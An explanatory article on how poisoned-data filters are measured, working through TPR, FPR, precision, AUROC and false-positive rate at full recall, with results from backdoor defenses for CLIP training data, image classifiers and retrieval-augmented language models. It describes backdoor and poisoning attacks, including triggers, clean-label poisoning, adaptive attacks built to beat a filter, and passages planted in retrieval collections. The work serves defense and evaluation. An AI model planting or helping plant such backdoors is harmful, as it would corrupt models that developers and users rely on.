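# Measuring poisoned-data filters: AUROC, true and false positive rates, and the cost of catching every poison

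## What a poisoned-data filter does and how its errors are counted

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training set so that the model learns something its developer never intended. Developers gather much of their data from the open web and from third parties, and nobody checks every item, so an attacker can slip a few in. Some attacks create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with captioned images. The attacker takes a picture of a deer, adds the trigger to it and replaces the caption with one about a cat. A model trained on enough of these pairs will treat any picture with the trigger as a cat and handle ordinary pictures much as before. Other poisoning attacks need no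 trigger and teach the model a wrong association.

A poisoned-data filter is meant to remove planted examples before the model learns from them. It gives every training example a suspicion score and flags those that score at or above some threshold. The defender drops the flagged examples and trains on the rest. Defenders usually know little about the attack. In *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the defender does not know whether the data contain any poison, which examples are poisoned, how many there are, or what the attacker wants.

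Many different measurements can serve as the score. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) measures how far each example lies along the direction in which the whole set varies most, on the theory that poisons stand out along it. Its examples go into a language model's prompt rather than its training set, but the filtering works the same way. CLIPScore, a common baseline for captioned images, measures how well the caption fits the image. A low CLIPScore is suspicious, so its sign has to be flipped to make higher scores mean more suspicious examples.

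The filter in *From Theory to Practice* flagged 873 of 50,285 examples, about 1.7%, under a rule meant to flag the top 2%. That count doesn't show how many of the flagged examples were poisoned, though the paper presents it as a success in isolating poison and sparing clean data. A rule that flags a fixed share of the highest-ranked examples will flag a similar number even if the dataset contains no poison. Measuring a filter requires knowing which examples are poisoned, and researchers usually know because they planted the poison themselves.

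The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of score. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) applies several threshold rules to the same scores, for one label-flipping attack on the truck and deer classes of an image dataset. A fixed cut at 0.5 flagged 2,981 examples and caught 91.3% of the poisons. Otsu's method, which picks the split that best separates the scores into two groups, flagged 5,746 and caught 99.1%. A third rule used 1,000 trusted clean examples to set the threshold so that about 2% of clean data would be flagged. It flagged 1,992 examples and caught 75.0% of the poisons. A rule that works on one detector's scores can fail on another's, and the cut at 0.5 caught only 4.1% of the poisons when a different detector was used on the same attack.

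Unlike those rules, an oracle threshold depends on the poison labels. For example, a researcher might pick the threshold that catches exactly 90% of the poisons. This is a fair way to compare two filters, but a real defender wouldn't have the labels needed to find that threshold.

### The four outcomes

A small invented example will do for all the definitions. Suppose a training set has 14 examples, 4 of them poisoned, and a filter scores them from 0 to 100:

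- poisoned: 95, 90, 80, 35
- clean: 85, 60, 55, 50, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5

The filter does fairly well here. Three of the poisons rank near the top, with one clean example among them, and one poison ranks in the middle of the clean data. With the threshold at 60, the filter flags five examples and keeps nine.

| | Flagged and dropped | Kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 3 (true positives) | 1 (false negative, a missed poison) |
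| Clean | 2 (false positives) | 8 (true negatives) |

"Positive" here means "flagged as poisoned", and "true" or "false" tells whether the flag was right. Four quantities follow from the table.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisons that the filter flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The poison rate is the share of the whole set that is poisoned, here 4 of 14, or about 29%. This rate is a property of the data, not of the filter. Precision depends heavily on the poison rate, which is far higher here than the 0.5% that Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments.

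People mix up the denominators of these metrics. TPR is the fraction of poisons that the filter flags, FPR is the fraction of clean examples that it flags, and precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are poisons. An FPR of 20% means that the filter discarded 20% of the clean examples, not that 20% of the discarded examples were clean. In the table above, 40% of the discarded examples were clean.

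The names of these measures also vary. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2025) lists recall and sensitivity as other names for the TPR, and positive predictive value (PPV) as another name for precision. Li and colleagues call the TPR "Poison Recall" and the FPR "Clean FPR", which are clumsier names but make clear which examples are in each denominator.

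Some papers report only raw counts, so readers have to calculate the rates themselves. *SAGE* (2026) lists the number of poisons identified and the total number of examples removed for each filter. In one attack on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, with 250 poisons planted, SAGE removed 187 examples on average, of which 126 were poisons, for a TPR of about 50% and a precision of about 67%. EPIC, a rival filter, removed about 40,000 examples and caught 87 poisons, for a TPR of 35% and a precision of about 0.2%. Calculating the FPR also requires the total number of clean examples.

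If a set contains no poison, the TPR is undefined because there are no poisoned examples to divide by. The FPR is still defined, and every flag is a false positive. Li and colleagues ran their filter, TraceGuard, on such sets, and it removed 5–10% of the data from single-source sets and 20% from mixed-source sets.

### Lowering the threshold step by step

The TPR and FPR at a given threshold make up an operating point. To find the operating points for every threshold, we start with the threshold above the highest score, where the filter flags nothing, and lower it past one example at a time.

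| Threshold | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 95 | none | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| 95 | poison | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | poison | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 85 | clean | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 80 | poison | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| 60 | clean | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 55 | clean | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 50 | clean | 75% | 40% | 43% |
| 35 | poison | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | clean | 100% | 50% | 44% |
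| 5 | the last five, all clean | 100% | 100% | 29% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. As the threshold is lowered, each poison flagged moves the curve up by a quarter, and each clean example flagged moves it right by a tenth. A perfect filter's curve would go straight up to 100% and then straight across, while random scores would roughly follow the diagonal. The plot doesn't show precision. Unlike the TPR and FPR, precision can go down as well as up as the threshold is lowered, and it ends at the poison rate once the filter flags everything.

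AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example the curve moves right once at a height of 50% (the clean example at 85), three times at 75%, and six times at 100%. Each move is 0.1 wide, so the area is

0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.875.

Counting pairs gives the same AUROC without a curve. Four poisons and ten clean examples make 40 pairs. The poisons at 95 and 90 outscore all ten clean examples, the poison at 80 outscores nine, and the one at 35 outscores six. The poison therefore scores higher in 35 of the 40 pairs, or 0.875. So AUROC is the probability that a random poison looks more suspicious than a random clean example.

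Each clean example adds one strip to the area, a tenth wide and as tall as the share of poisons that score above it. Adding up the strips therefore gives the share of all poison-clean pairs in which the poison scores higher.

Papers on poison filters also often report the FPR at 100% TPR, or FPR@100%TPR, which Chen and colleagues define as the false-positive rate when the filter detects every poisoned pair. This is the share of clean examples that score at or above the lowest-scoring poison when the threshold is set at that poison's score. In the example, that poison scores 35 and four of the ten clean examples score above it, so FPR@100%TPR is 40%. The threshold is an oracle threshold, since only someone with the labels knows that the lowest-scoring poison is at 35.

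Tied scores need a rule. Suppose the clean example at 30 had scored 35, the same as the lowest-scoring poison. AUROC counts the tied pair as half a win, so the total falls from 35 wins to 34.5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.863. FPR@100%TPR rises from 40% to 50%, because any threshold that catches the poison also catches the clean example tied with it.

A paper may also report a plain TPR alongside FPR@100%TPR, and the two may come from different thresholds. Against an attack called Blended, Chen and colleagues report a TPR of 98.96% for their filter, CASCADE, in one table and an FPR@100%TPR of 3.20% in another. These figures don't describe a single operating point, because a filter with a TPR of 98.96% misses some of the poison, while the 3.20% was measured at a looser threshold that catches all of it.

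### After training

Everything so far describes which examples the filter keeps and removes. To find out whether the attack still works, the researcher has to train a model on the examples that remain and test it.

Two measures are standard for backdoors. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues put the trigger on test images from every class except the attacker's target and count how many the model assigns to the target. They leave out the target class because, if the target is "banana", labeling a picture of a banana "banana" is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defender wants a low ASR and a high CA.

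A backdoor cannot be detected from CA alone. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an undefended model had an ASR of 80.37% averaged over nine attacks, but its average CA was 58.90%, close to the 59.69% of a model trained on clean data.

A filter's TPR and FPR are not enough to predict the ASR and CA of a model trained on the data it keeps, either. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran several filters on a poisoned image set and then fine-tuned a classifier on what each one kept. With no filter, the ASR under BadNets, a simple backdoor attack, was 92.21% and the CA was 85.04%. Activation clustering, which looks for poisons as a separate group in the model's internal representations, had a TPR of 71.92% and an FPR of 5.61%, and the ASR afterwards was still 76.02%. Another filter, ASSET, had a TPR of only 32.16% and an FPR of 1.23%, yet the ASR was lower, at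 64.68%. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the order of the two ASRs is weak evidence about which filter protects the model better.

### When "positive" means something else

All the definitions above take poison as the positive class. Not every paper does, and some switch partway through.

Zhang and colleagues use "positive" in two opposite ways. When they test existing filters, as in the figures just given, they use TPR and FPR in the ordinary way, with poisons as the positives. Their own method looks for a small "seed" of trusted examples, 1% of each class in the main test, so the positives are clean examples and a "false positive" is a poison that slipped into the seed. They report 100% precision in 212 of 225 scenarios, which means that every example in the seed was clean.

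In seed selection, a false positive is a poison kept in the seed, which is a false negative in the four-outcome table. Precision is the share of kept examples that are clean. Of the 14 examples, the six with the lowest scores are all clean, so a seed made of those six has no false positives and 100% precision. A filter that keeps the same six and drops the other eight has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 40%. Adding the seventh-lowest example, a poison with a score of 35, gives the seed one false positive and lowers its precision to 86%. The filter's TPR falls to 75%, while its FPR stays at 40%.

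A filter can therefore have perfect precision in this sense while discarding nearly everything. A 1% seed leaves out about 99% of the clean data. Later stages grow the seed into a full training set, so this is not a fault in the method, but the seed's precision cannot be compared with another filter's.

The second trap is a statistical term, "type I error", whose meaning depends on the null hypothesis. A type I error is rejecting the null when it is true. In anomaly detection the null is usually "this example is normal", and rejecting it flags the example. A type I error is then a clean example discarded, so a test that holds type I errors to 5% holds the FPR to 5%. Chen and colleagues describe this version in their background section but reverse it for CASCADE. There the null is "this pair is poisoned", rejecting it lets the pair into the training set, and a type I error is a missed poison.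 Setting their error level ε to 0.05 therefore caps the share of poisons missed at 5%, which guarantees a TPR of at least 95% but guarantees nothing about the FPR.

The proof of this guarantee assumes that the poison under test and the reference set of suspected poisons come from the same distribution, which the paper calls an idealisation. The test is also CASCADE's second stage, and poisons that the first stage accepts as clean never reach it, so the TPR of the whole filter could fall below 95%.

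| What the source calls it | What happened | With poison as the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| False positive, when selecting clean data (Zhang and colleagues) | A poison was kept | False negative; lowers the TPR |
| Precision, when selecting clean data (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of kept examples that are clean | True negatives ÷ all kept examples |
| Type I error, null "poisoned" (Chen and colleagues, for CASCADE) | A poison was kept | False negative; its rate is 1 − TPR |
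| Type I error, null "normal" (usual in anomaly detection) | A clean example was dropped | False positive; its rate is the FPR |

AUROC stays the same if clean becomes the positive class and the score is reversed to measure trust, because the same 35 of the 40 pairs are in the right order. FPR@100%TPR changes, because 100% TPR now means keeping every clean example, and the FPR becomes the share of poisons kept with them. On the 14 examples that share is 50%, because two of the four poisons, at 80 and 35, have lower suspicion scores than the most suspicious clean example.

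## The case for AUROC as the main number

To report a TPR and an FPR, a researcher must pick a threshold, and another researcher with the same scores might pick a different one. AUROC avoids this because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses AUROC for this reason to evaluate detectors of images altered to fool a classifier. It doesn't report accuracy, which also depends on the threshold, because the right threshold depends on how a practitioner weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

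AUROC also stays the same when the poison rate changes, as long as poisons and clean examples keep the same score distributions. Suppose we replace each clean example among the 14 from the previous section with 100 copies, which gives 4 poisons and 1,000 clean examples. The poison rate falls from 29% to 0.4%, but the poison still scores higher in 87.5% of the pairs, so AUROC remains 0.875. Precision at a threshold of 60 falls from 60% to about 1.5%, because the filter now flags 200 clean examples and 3 poisons. The TPR and FPR don't change either, so AUROC has this advantage only over precision. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw this insensitivity to class proportions as a drawback. They wrote that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and they also reported a precision-based measure.

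The third argument is that AUROC uses every poison, so one odd example barely changes it. Suppose a filter ranks 999 of 1,000 poisons above all the clean data and the last one below all of it, perhaps because image preprocessing cropped out its trigger. That poison ranks below the clean example in all its pairs, but these are only a thousandth of all pairs, so AUROC is 0.999 instead of 1. FPR@100%TPR is 100% instead of 0%. If the odd poison is harmless, AUROC is the fairer measure of the filter. A high AUROC puts an upper bound on FPR@100%TPR, but the bound is very loose with this many poisons.

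### Ranking poisons in CLIP training data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use AUROC as their main number in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) trains a model on captioned images to represent each image and its caption internally with similar lists of numbers. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by poisoning 0.01% of its training data, or about 230 of the 2.3 million image-caption pairs that Huang and colleagues could still download from the CC3M dataset.

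Huang and colleagues assume a defender who controls the training but doesn't know the poison rate, the trigger, the attacker's target or which pairs are poisoned. The defender therefore can't know how many pairs to remove. They suggest setting the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, or removing a fixed percentage of the data. Either choice is partly a guess, so they treat correct ranking as the most crucial objective. If nearly all the poisons rank near the top, many different cutoffs will work.

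They give a second reason in an appendix, where they also report the FPR at 95% TPR. They call AUROC "the preferred metric" because a defender can hardly set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of the poison. This is a weaker reason to care about the whole ranking than the defender's ignorance of the poison rate. Setting the 95% threshold does require knowing which examples are poisoned, but so does computing AUROC, and AUROC isn't a setting at which a defender can run a filter. It is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, and much of that range would mean throwing away half the dataset or more.

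Most of the detectors that Huang and colleagues favour look for images in sparse regions of the representation space, because poisoned images tend to sit apart from clean ones. The simplest, k-dist, is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 16. SLOF divides that distance by the same distance for each of the 16 neighbours and averages the ratios, so an image scores high if its surroundings are sparser than its neighbours'. LID estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, and iForest is a general-purpose outlier detector. Huang and colleagues compared these with three methods from earlier work on poisoning. ABL flags examples with a low training loss, CD measures how much of an image must be kept for the model to produce the same output, and SafeCLIP includes its own detection step.

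The table gives AUROC in percent for five of the ten attacks, with each of two image encoders (the part of the model that reads the image).

| Encoder and attack | ABL | CD | SafeCLIP | LID | iForest | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, small patch | 27.86 | 97.17 | 83.42 | 99.29 | 99.73 | 99.75 | 99.86 |
| ResNet-50, clean label | 63.50 | 48.68 | 46.93 | 88.23 | 94.01 | 96.75 | 97.10 |
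| ResNet-50, blended image | 60.07 | 99.64 | 57.01 | 54.94 | 99.80 | 99.82 | 99.88 |
| ResNet-50, several triggers and targets | 53.24 | 95.33 | 78.10 | 97.11 | 98.32 | 98.50 | 98.74 |
| ResNet-50, one chosen image, no trigger | 55.37 | 99.99 | 81.71 | 80.60 | 99.95 | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| ViT-B-16, small patch | 29.19 | 8.40 | 85.88 | 45.36 | 88.39 | 98.48 | 96.42 |
| ViT-B-16, clean label | 57.78 | 50.30 | 44.24 | 70.28 | 54.73 | 69.22 | 71.48 |
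| ViT-B-16, blended image | 65.43 | 96.36 | 47.57 | 12.92 | 89.24 | 99.68 | 88.43 |
| ViT-B-16, several triggers and targets | 30.29 | 51.70 | 79.64 | 77.92 | 73.11 | 78.28 | 86.16 |
| ViT-B-16, one chosen image, no trigger | 58.79 | 54.63 | 92.03 | 79.00 | 81.88 | 95.71 | 98.51 |

Both k-dist and SLOF scored at least 96.75 on all ten attacks with ResNet-50. DAO, a refinement of SLOF, did about as well. The hardest attack was "clean label", in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. Results with ViT-B-16 were more mixed. SLOF scored only 71.48 on the clean-label attack, though that attack also worked poorly, with an ASR of 19%. Huang and colleagues point out that the defender can filter with ResNet-50 and then train any other encoder on the remaining data.

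SLOF's lead over k-dist with ResNet-50 is mostly under a tenth of a point, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so I wouldn't conclude much from it. With ViT-B-16, each method beat the other on five attacks.

Even a very high AUROC can leave many clean examples ranked above a poison. One minus AUROC is the average share of clean examples that outrank a poison. For SLOF on the ResNet-50 patch attack, that share is 0.14%, so in a set of 2.3 million pairs, about 3,200 clean pairs rank above the average poison.

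### Does AUROC change the price of an error?

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) raises the main theoretical objection to AUROC. Suppose missing a poison is r times as bad as discarding a clean example. For each value of r, some threshold minimizes the filter's total loss. A researcher who doesn't know r can average these minimum losses over a range of values, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Hand proved that AUROC is a rescaled version of such an average, but that the weights come from the filter's own scores.

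An invented example shows how. Two filters each sort 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, into a suspicious group and an ordinary group.

| | Suspicious group | Ordinary group | AUROC | Weights implied by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 50 poisons, 50 clean | 50 poisons, 850 clean | 0.72 | 10% on r = 1, 90% on r = 17 |
| Filter B | 90 poisons, 210 clean | 10 poisons, 690 clean | 0.83 | 30% on r = 2.3, 70% on r = 69 |

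Each r in the last column is the number of clean examples per poison in one group. Flagging that group breaks even when missing one poison is as bad as flagging r clean examples. Each weight is the group's share of the data. AUROC therefore scores filter A mostly as if missing one poison were as bad as flagging 17 clean examples, and filter B mostly as if it were as bad as flagging 69.

Hand calls this incoherent because how bad a missed poison is depends on the problem, not on which filter someone is testing. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

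The example also shows that AUROC doesn't account for how harmful a missed poison is relative to a discarded clean example, an older and better-known weakness that Hand also mentions. If missing one poison is as bad as discarding three clean examples, flagging the suspicious group does as much total harm as discarding 200 clean examples with filter A and 240 with filter B, so A is better. If missing one poison is as bad as discarding five, the totals are 300 and 260, so B is better. B has the higher AUROC in both cases.

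Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses one fixed weighting for every filter. The default weighting peaks where both errors are equally bad, and the alternative he suggests for when one error is worse peaks where that error is three times as bad. Both ratios look low for a filter where a few hundred missed poisons can plant a backdoor, though Hand tells researchers to use their own weighting if they know more. The H measure also changes with the poison rate. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) report that it has been widely adopted, and answer later questions about its coherence and choice of weights.

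Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's derivation but reject one of its assumptions. Hand assumes that the user always finds the best threshold for a given cost, and in practice users often can't. Flach and colleagues instead pick an example at random and use its score as the threshold. Separately, they pick the relative cost of the two errors at random, with all values equally likely. If the two classes count equally, the expected loss is

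(1 − AUROC) ÷ 2 + 1/4.

A perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25 rather than zero because the threshold is random, and a completely reversed ranking has an expected loss of 0.75. This calculation uses the same costs for every filter, which removes the incoherence.

For a poison filter I don't think this helps much. A threshold taken from a random example would discard about half of the clean data on average, and no defender would choose one that way. Flach and colleagues also give a version that keeps the real class proportions. With a poison rate of π, the expected loss is

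2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) ÷ 2.

This average loss is coherent, but it hardly distinguishes a useless filter from a perfect one. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it is 0.500 for a random ranking and 0.499 for a perfect one.

Their other, much stronger reply is that Hand's criticism applies to AUROC as a summary of classification costs. It doesn't apply to AUROC as the probability that a random poison outranks a random clean example, which means the same thing for every filter. Huang and colleagues use AUROC in this second sense, so Hand's objection doesn't undermine their ranking results. It does undermine the claim that a filter with a higher AUROC will lead to lower losses for the defender. To compare losses, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing thresholds by whatever method the available information allows and comparing the resulting expected losses.

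### When the score points the wrong way

Random scores would get an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that almost every poison scores below almost every clean example, so the score separates the two groups nearly perfectly, but the filter discards the wrong one. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98, and Hand notes that any AUROC below 0.5 can be improved this way.

The trouble is knowing when to reverse it. Huang and colleagues varied the poison rate for the patch attack with ResNet-50 and got these AUROCs, again in percent:

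| Poison rate | LID | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.29 | 99.75 | 99.86 |
| 0.1% | 69.82 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| 10% | 1.18 | 95.39 | 63.00 |

Poisons have high LID scores when they are rare and low ones when they are common. Dropping the images with the highest LID would remove most of the poison at a poison rate of 0.01% and almost none of it at 5%. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate therefore can't safely choose whether to drop high or low scores. The table also shows that AUROC can change with the poison rate. It stays constant when the score distributions stay fixed, but these detectors compare each image with its neighbours, and adding poisons changes the neighbours. At 10% poison, SLOF's AUROC recovered to 99.99 when Huang and colleagues raised k from 16 to 256.

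CD has a similar problem. In ordinary supervised learning, a low CD score marks a poison. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in CLIP and reversed the rule, which worked for nine of the ten attacks with ResNet-50. With ViT-B-16, the reversed rule had an AUROC of 8.40 on the patch attack, so the original rule would have had 91.60.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found the same kind of failure outside training data. They studied systems that fetch passages from a document collection to help a language model answer a question. The attacker plants passages in the collection. The detectors check how well the five fetched passages match the question, and the system declines to answer if the set looks suspicious. Each "example" here is a set of five passages.

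Two of the detectors measure contrast between the passages' match scores. Their AUROC fell from 0.999 with one planted passage per question to 0.46 with five. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, all five fetched passages were then planted, which left no genuine passage to contrast with them. A third detector uses the lowest of the five match scores. Its AUROC with five planted passages was 0.000, probably because it treats a weak match as suspicious, while every planted passage was written to match the question well.

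Reversing the sign would do little for the first two detectors, since 0.46 would only become 0.54, but it would give the third a perfect AUROC. Dahal and Xiong refuse to do this because choosing the direction after seeing the attack would tune the detector on that attack. I think they are right. A defender has to fix the direction before knowing what the attacker did, and a researcher who reverses every result below 0.5 can never report that a detector is worse than chance. With the direction fixed in advance, the third detector would have had to flag essentially every clean set to catch even one of the poisoned ones.

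## The case for the false-positive rate at full recall

AUROC can be close to 1 even when a few poisons rank deep among the clean data, and a defender who filters by that ranking will probably train on those few. If a few are enough to plant the backdoor, catching most of the poison achieves little. FPR@100%TPR is useful in that case because it measures the fraction of clean data the defender must discard to remove all the poison.

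There is some evidence that partial removal fails. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) filtered several poisoned image sets and retrained a classifier on the remaining images. One test used a 200-class subset of ImageNet in which 10% of the images carried the Blended trigger. The filter caught 93.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the clean ones, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 99.6% to 89.3%. The surviving poisons made up about 0.7% of the images left for training.

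Their test of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, provides even stronger evidence. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the filter's TPR averaged 88% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and the ASR after retraining averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. These figures are about what we would expect if the filter caught essentially every poison in two runs, reducing the ASR to about zero, but caught only about 64% in the third, leaving the backdoor almost intact.

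Both tests show that a filter with a seemingly high TPR can leave enough poison to keep a backdoor working, but neither shows that a single surviving poison is dangerous.

### Computing it

As in the 14-example set from the first section, the researcher sets the threshold at the lowest score any poison received, counts the clean examples at or above it, and divides by the total number of clean examples. The researcher doesn't need to draw an ROC curve or even sort the scores.

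The same method works for a lower target. To find the FPR at 95% TPR, we go down the poisons from most to least suspicious and stop at the first one that brings the TPR to at least 95%. In the 14-example set, the FPR is 10% at 75% TPR and 40% at 100% TPR, so catching the last poison raises the FPR by 30 percentage points. With fewer than 20 poisons, the FPR is the same at 95% and 100% TPR, because missing one poison brings the TPR below 95%.

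Every clean example that ties with the lowest-scoring poison counts as a false positive, so ties can greatly raise the false-positive rate of a filter with coarse scores. Scaled prediction consistency (SPC), the method that Pal and colleagues set out to improve, multiplies an image's pixel values by 2, by 3 and so on up to 12, then scores the image by the share of these 11 brightened copies that the model puts in the same class as the original. A poisoned image should score high because its trigger keeps forcing the same class. But SPC has only 12 possible scores, so many images tie. Pal and colleagues found that some poisoned images score low because pixel values have a maximum, so brightening can wipe out the trigger. If even one poison scores 0, every clean image scores at or above it, and FPR@100%TPR is 100% however high the other poisons score.

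A filter that outputs only yes or no has a single operating point. If it catches every poison, its FPR@100%TPR is just its FPR. If it misses even one, the formula gives 100%, because the missed poison has the same score ("no") as every clean example the filter kept. It is better to report the filter's TPR and FPR directly. *SCR* (2026) does this for a filter that caught at least 98% of the poisons in every setting, with a mean FPR below 2% on each of three datasets. *SAGE* gives counts from which readers can estimate both rates. On CIFAR-10 it caught more than 480 of 500 poisons and removed between 769 and 995 images in total, so it discarded at most about 1% of the clean images. Neither paper's figures show how many more clean images a defender would lose by catching the last few poisons.

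A filter that scores every example can reach 100% TPR by flagging everything, but a two-stage filter may not be able to. Suppose the first stage permanently accepts 6,000 of 10,000 clean examples and, by mistake, 3 of 1,000 poisons. The TPR then can't exceed 99.7%, however loose the second stage's threshold is. To compute FPR@100%TPR anyway, a researcher could tie all the accepted examples at the bottom of the ranking, which makes it 100%, or order them by their first-stage scores, which might give a much lower figure. Reporting the highest TPR the filter reached, and the FPR at that point, avoids having to choose between these rankings.

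Like the TPR, the measure is undefined if the dataset contains no poison.

### CASCADE

Chen and colleagues, who published their filter CASCADE in August 2026, list FPR@100%TPR among their measures of detection quality, next to TPR and AUROC.

CASCADE looks for poisoned image-caption pairs in two stages. The first checks whether the caption fits the image. CLIPScore does this by comparing the two directly, but some clean captions fit their images loosely, so their scores overlap with those of poisoned pairs. As a reference point, CASCADE uses a captioning model to convert each image into a representation of the caption it should have. The first-stage score is the difference between how well the image matches this generated caption and how well it matches the real one. The difference should be small for a clean pair and large for a poisoned one, such as a picture of a deer with a caption about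 a cat.

CASCADE then models the distribution of these differences as a mixture of three bell curves. It accepts a pair as clean if it has more than an 80% probability of belonging to the curve with the lowest mean. It sets aside the 100 pairs with the largest differences as suspected poisons and sends the rest to the second stage.

The second stage uses only the captions. An attacker who wants the trigger to mean "banana" has to write many captions about bananas, so poisoned captions resemble each other. CASCADE compares each remaining caption with those of the 100 suspects and treats a close resemblance as suspicious. It then classifies the caption with a statistical test, which has a guarantee about missed poisons that holds under idealised conditions. This stage depends on most of the suspects being real poisons, and across eight attacks, between 92% and 98% of them were.

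For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of CC3M with each of nine attacks, usually with "banana" as the target. These are the averages over the nine attacks:

| Filter | FPR@100%TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 5.79% | 0.9867 |
| DAO | 7.85% | 0.9294 |
| CLIPScore | 45.84% | 0.9614 |
| SafeCLIP | 61.93% | 0.7004 |
| ABL | 80.30% | 0.5811 |

CLIPScore shows why someone might prefer the false-positive rate in the first column. Catching every poison with CLIPScore would mean discarding nearly half of the clean data, even though its AUROC is a respectable 0.96. DAO's row is less certain than the others because its FPR and AUROC are inconsistent with each other on two of the nine attacks.

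Chen and colleagues also tried attacks designed to beat CASCADE. They optimised the trigger so that the image itself would look like the target to CLIP, which weakens the first stage. This raised the average FPR@100%TPR to 8.76%. To weaken the second stage as well, they varied the captions. Paraphrasing them raised the figure to 10.99%, and replacing them with newly written descriptions of the target raised it to 11.38%, about twice the original. AUROC fell only from 0.9867 to 0.9385 in that last case. (The paper's text puts the increases in FPR at 3.69 to 6.31 points, but the figures in its table give 2.97 to 5.59.)

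FPR@100%TPR requires a single ranking of every pair, but CASCADE's two stages produce different kinds of score, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they combined them. This omission matters for all of these results. CASCADE's first stage can permanently accept a poison, so another team could get different figures from the same experiment by combining the scores differently.

### What 5.79% means in image-caption pairs

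To turn the percentage into a count, we need to know how many pairs CASCADE scored. Chen and colleagues describe CC3M as a dataset of about 3.3 million pairs but do not give the size of the set they used.

Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* reports 3,318,333 pairs in the full training split. If CASCADE scored all of them and 0.5% were poisoned, removing the poisoned pairs (about 16,600) at an FPR of 5.79% would also discard about 191,000 clean pairs.

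The real set was probably smaller. Google distributes CC3M as a list of web addresses, and some of the images have since disappeared. *cc3m-wds*, a copy downloaded in December 2021, has 2,905,954 of the pairs. Many backdoor experiments use far fewer. According to *GARD* (2026), the usual setup takes 500,000 random pairs from CC3M, poisons 1,500 of them and trains for 10 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of one in a million. CASCADE uses the same training settings, which suggests but doesn't prove that Chen and colleagues used the smaller set too.

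| Pairs scored | Poisons at 0.5% | Clean pairs discarded at 5.79% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,318,333 (the full list) | 16,600 | 191,000 |
| 2,905,954 (the 2021 copy) | 14,500 | 167,000 |
| 500,000 (the common subset) | 2,500 | 28,800 |

The poison rate doesn't answer the question. Chen and colleagues cite *CleanCLIP* (2023) for the 0.5% rate, but *CleanCLIP* applied most of its attacks to 1,500 CC3M images, which is about 0.05% of the full list or 0.3% of the common subset.

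In every row of the table, the filter discards between 11 and 12 clean pairs for each poison. The percentage is an average over nine attacks, and two hard ones raise it, so the filter would discard fewer clean pairs on most attacks.

### Where the measure came from

Poison researchers took this kind of measure from out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early example, introduced a detector called ODIN and reported its FPR at 95% TPR. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN cut this FPR eightfold, from 34.7% to 4.3%, while AUROC rose by less than four points, from 95.3% to 99.1%.

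In that paper the normal images are the positives, so a TPR of 95% means the detector accepts 95% of the normal images, and the FPR is the share of foreign images it also accepts.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) swapped the classes and treated anomalies as the positives, as FPR@100%TPR does. It measures the chance that a normal example raises a false alarm when the detector catches N% of the anomalies, with N set to 95 for images and 90 for text. The paper added this measure to AUROC because a strict threshold allows "clear comparisons among strong detectors". *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses the same version and describes the procedure, which is to choose what share of the anomalies to detect, calculate the threshold that detects that share, and count the false alarms.

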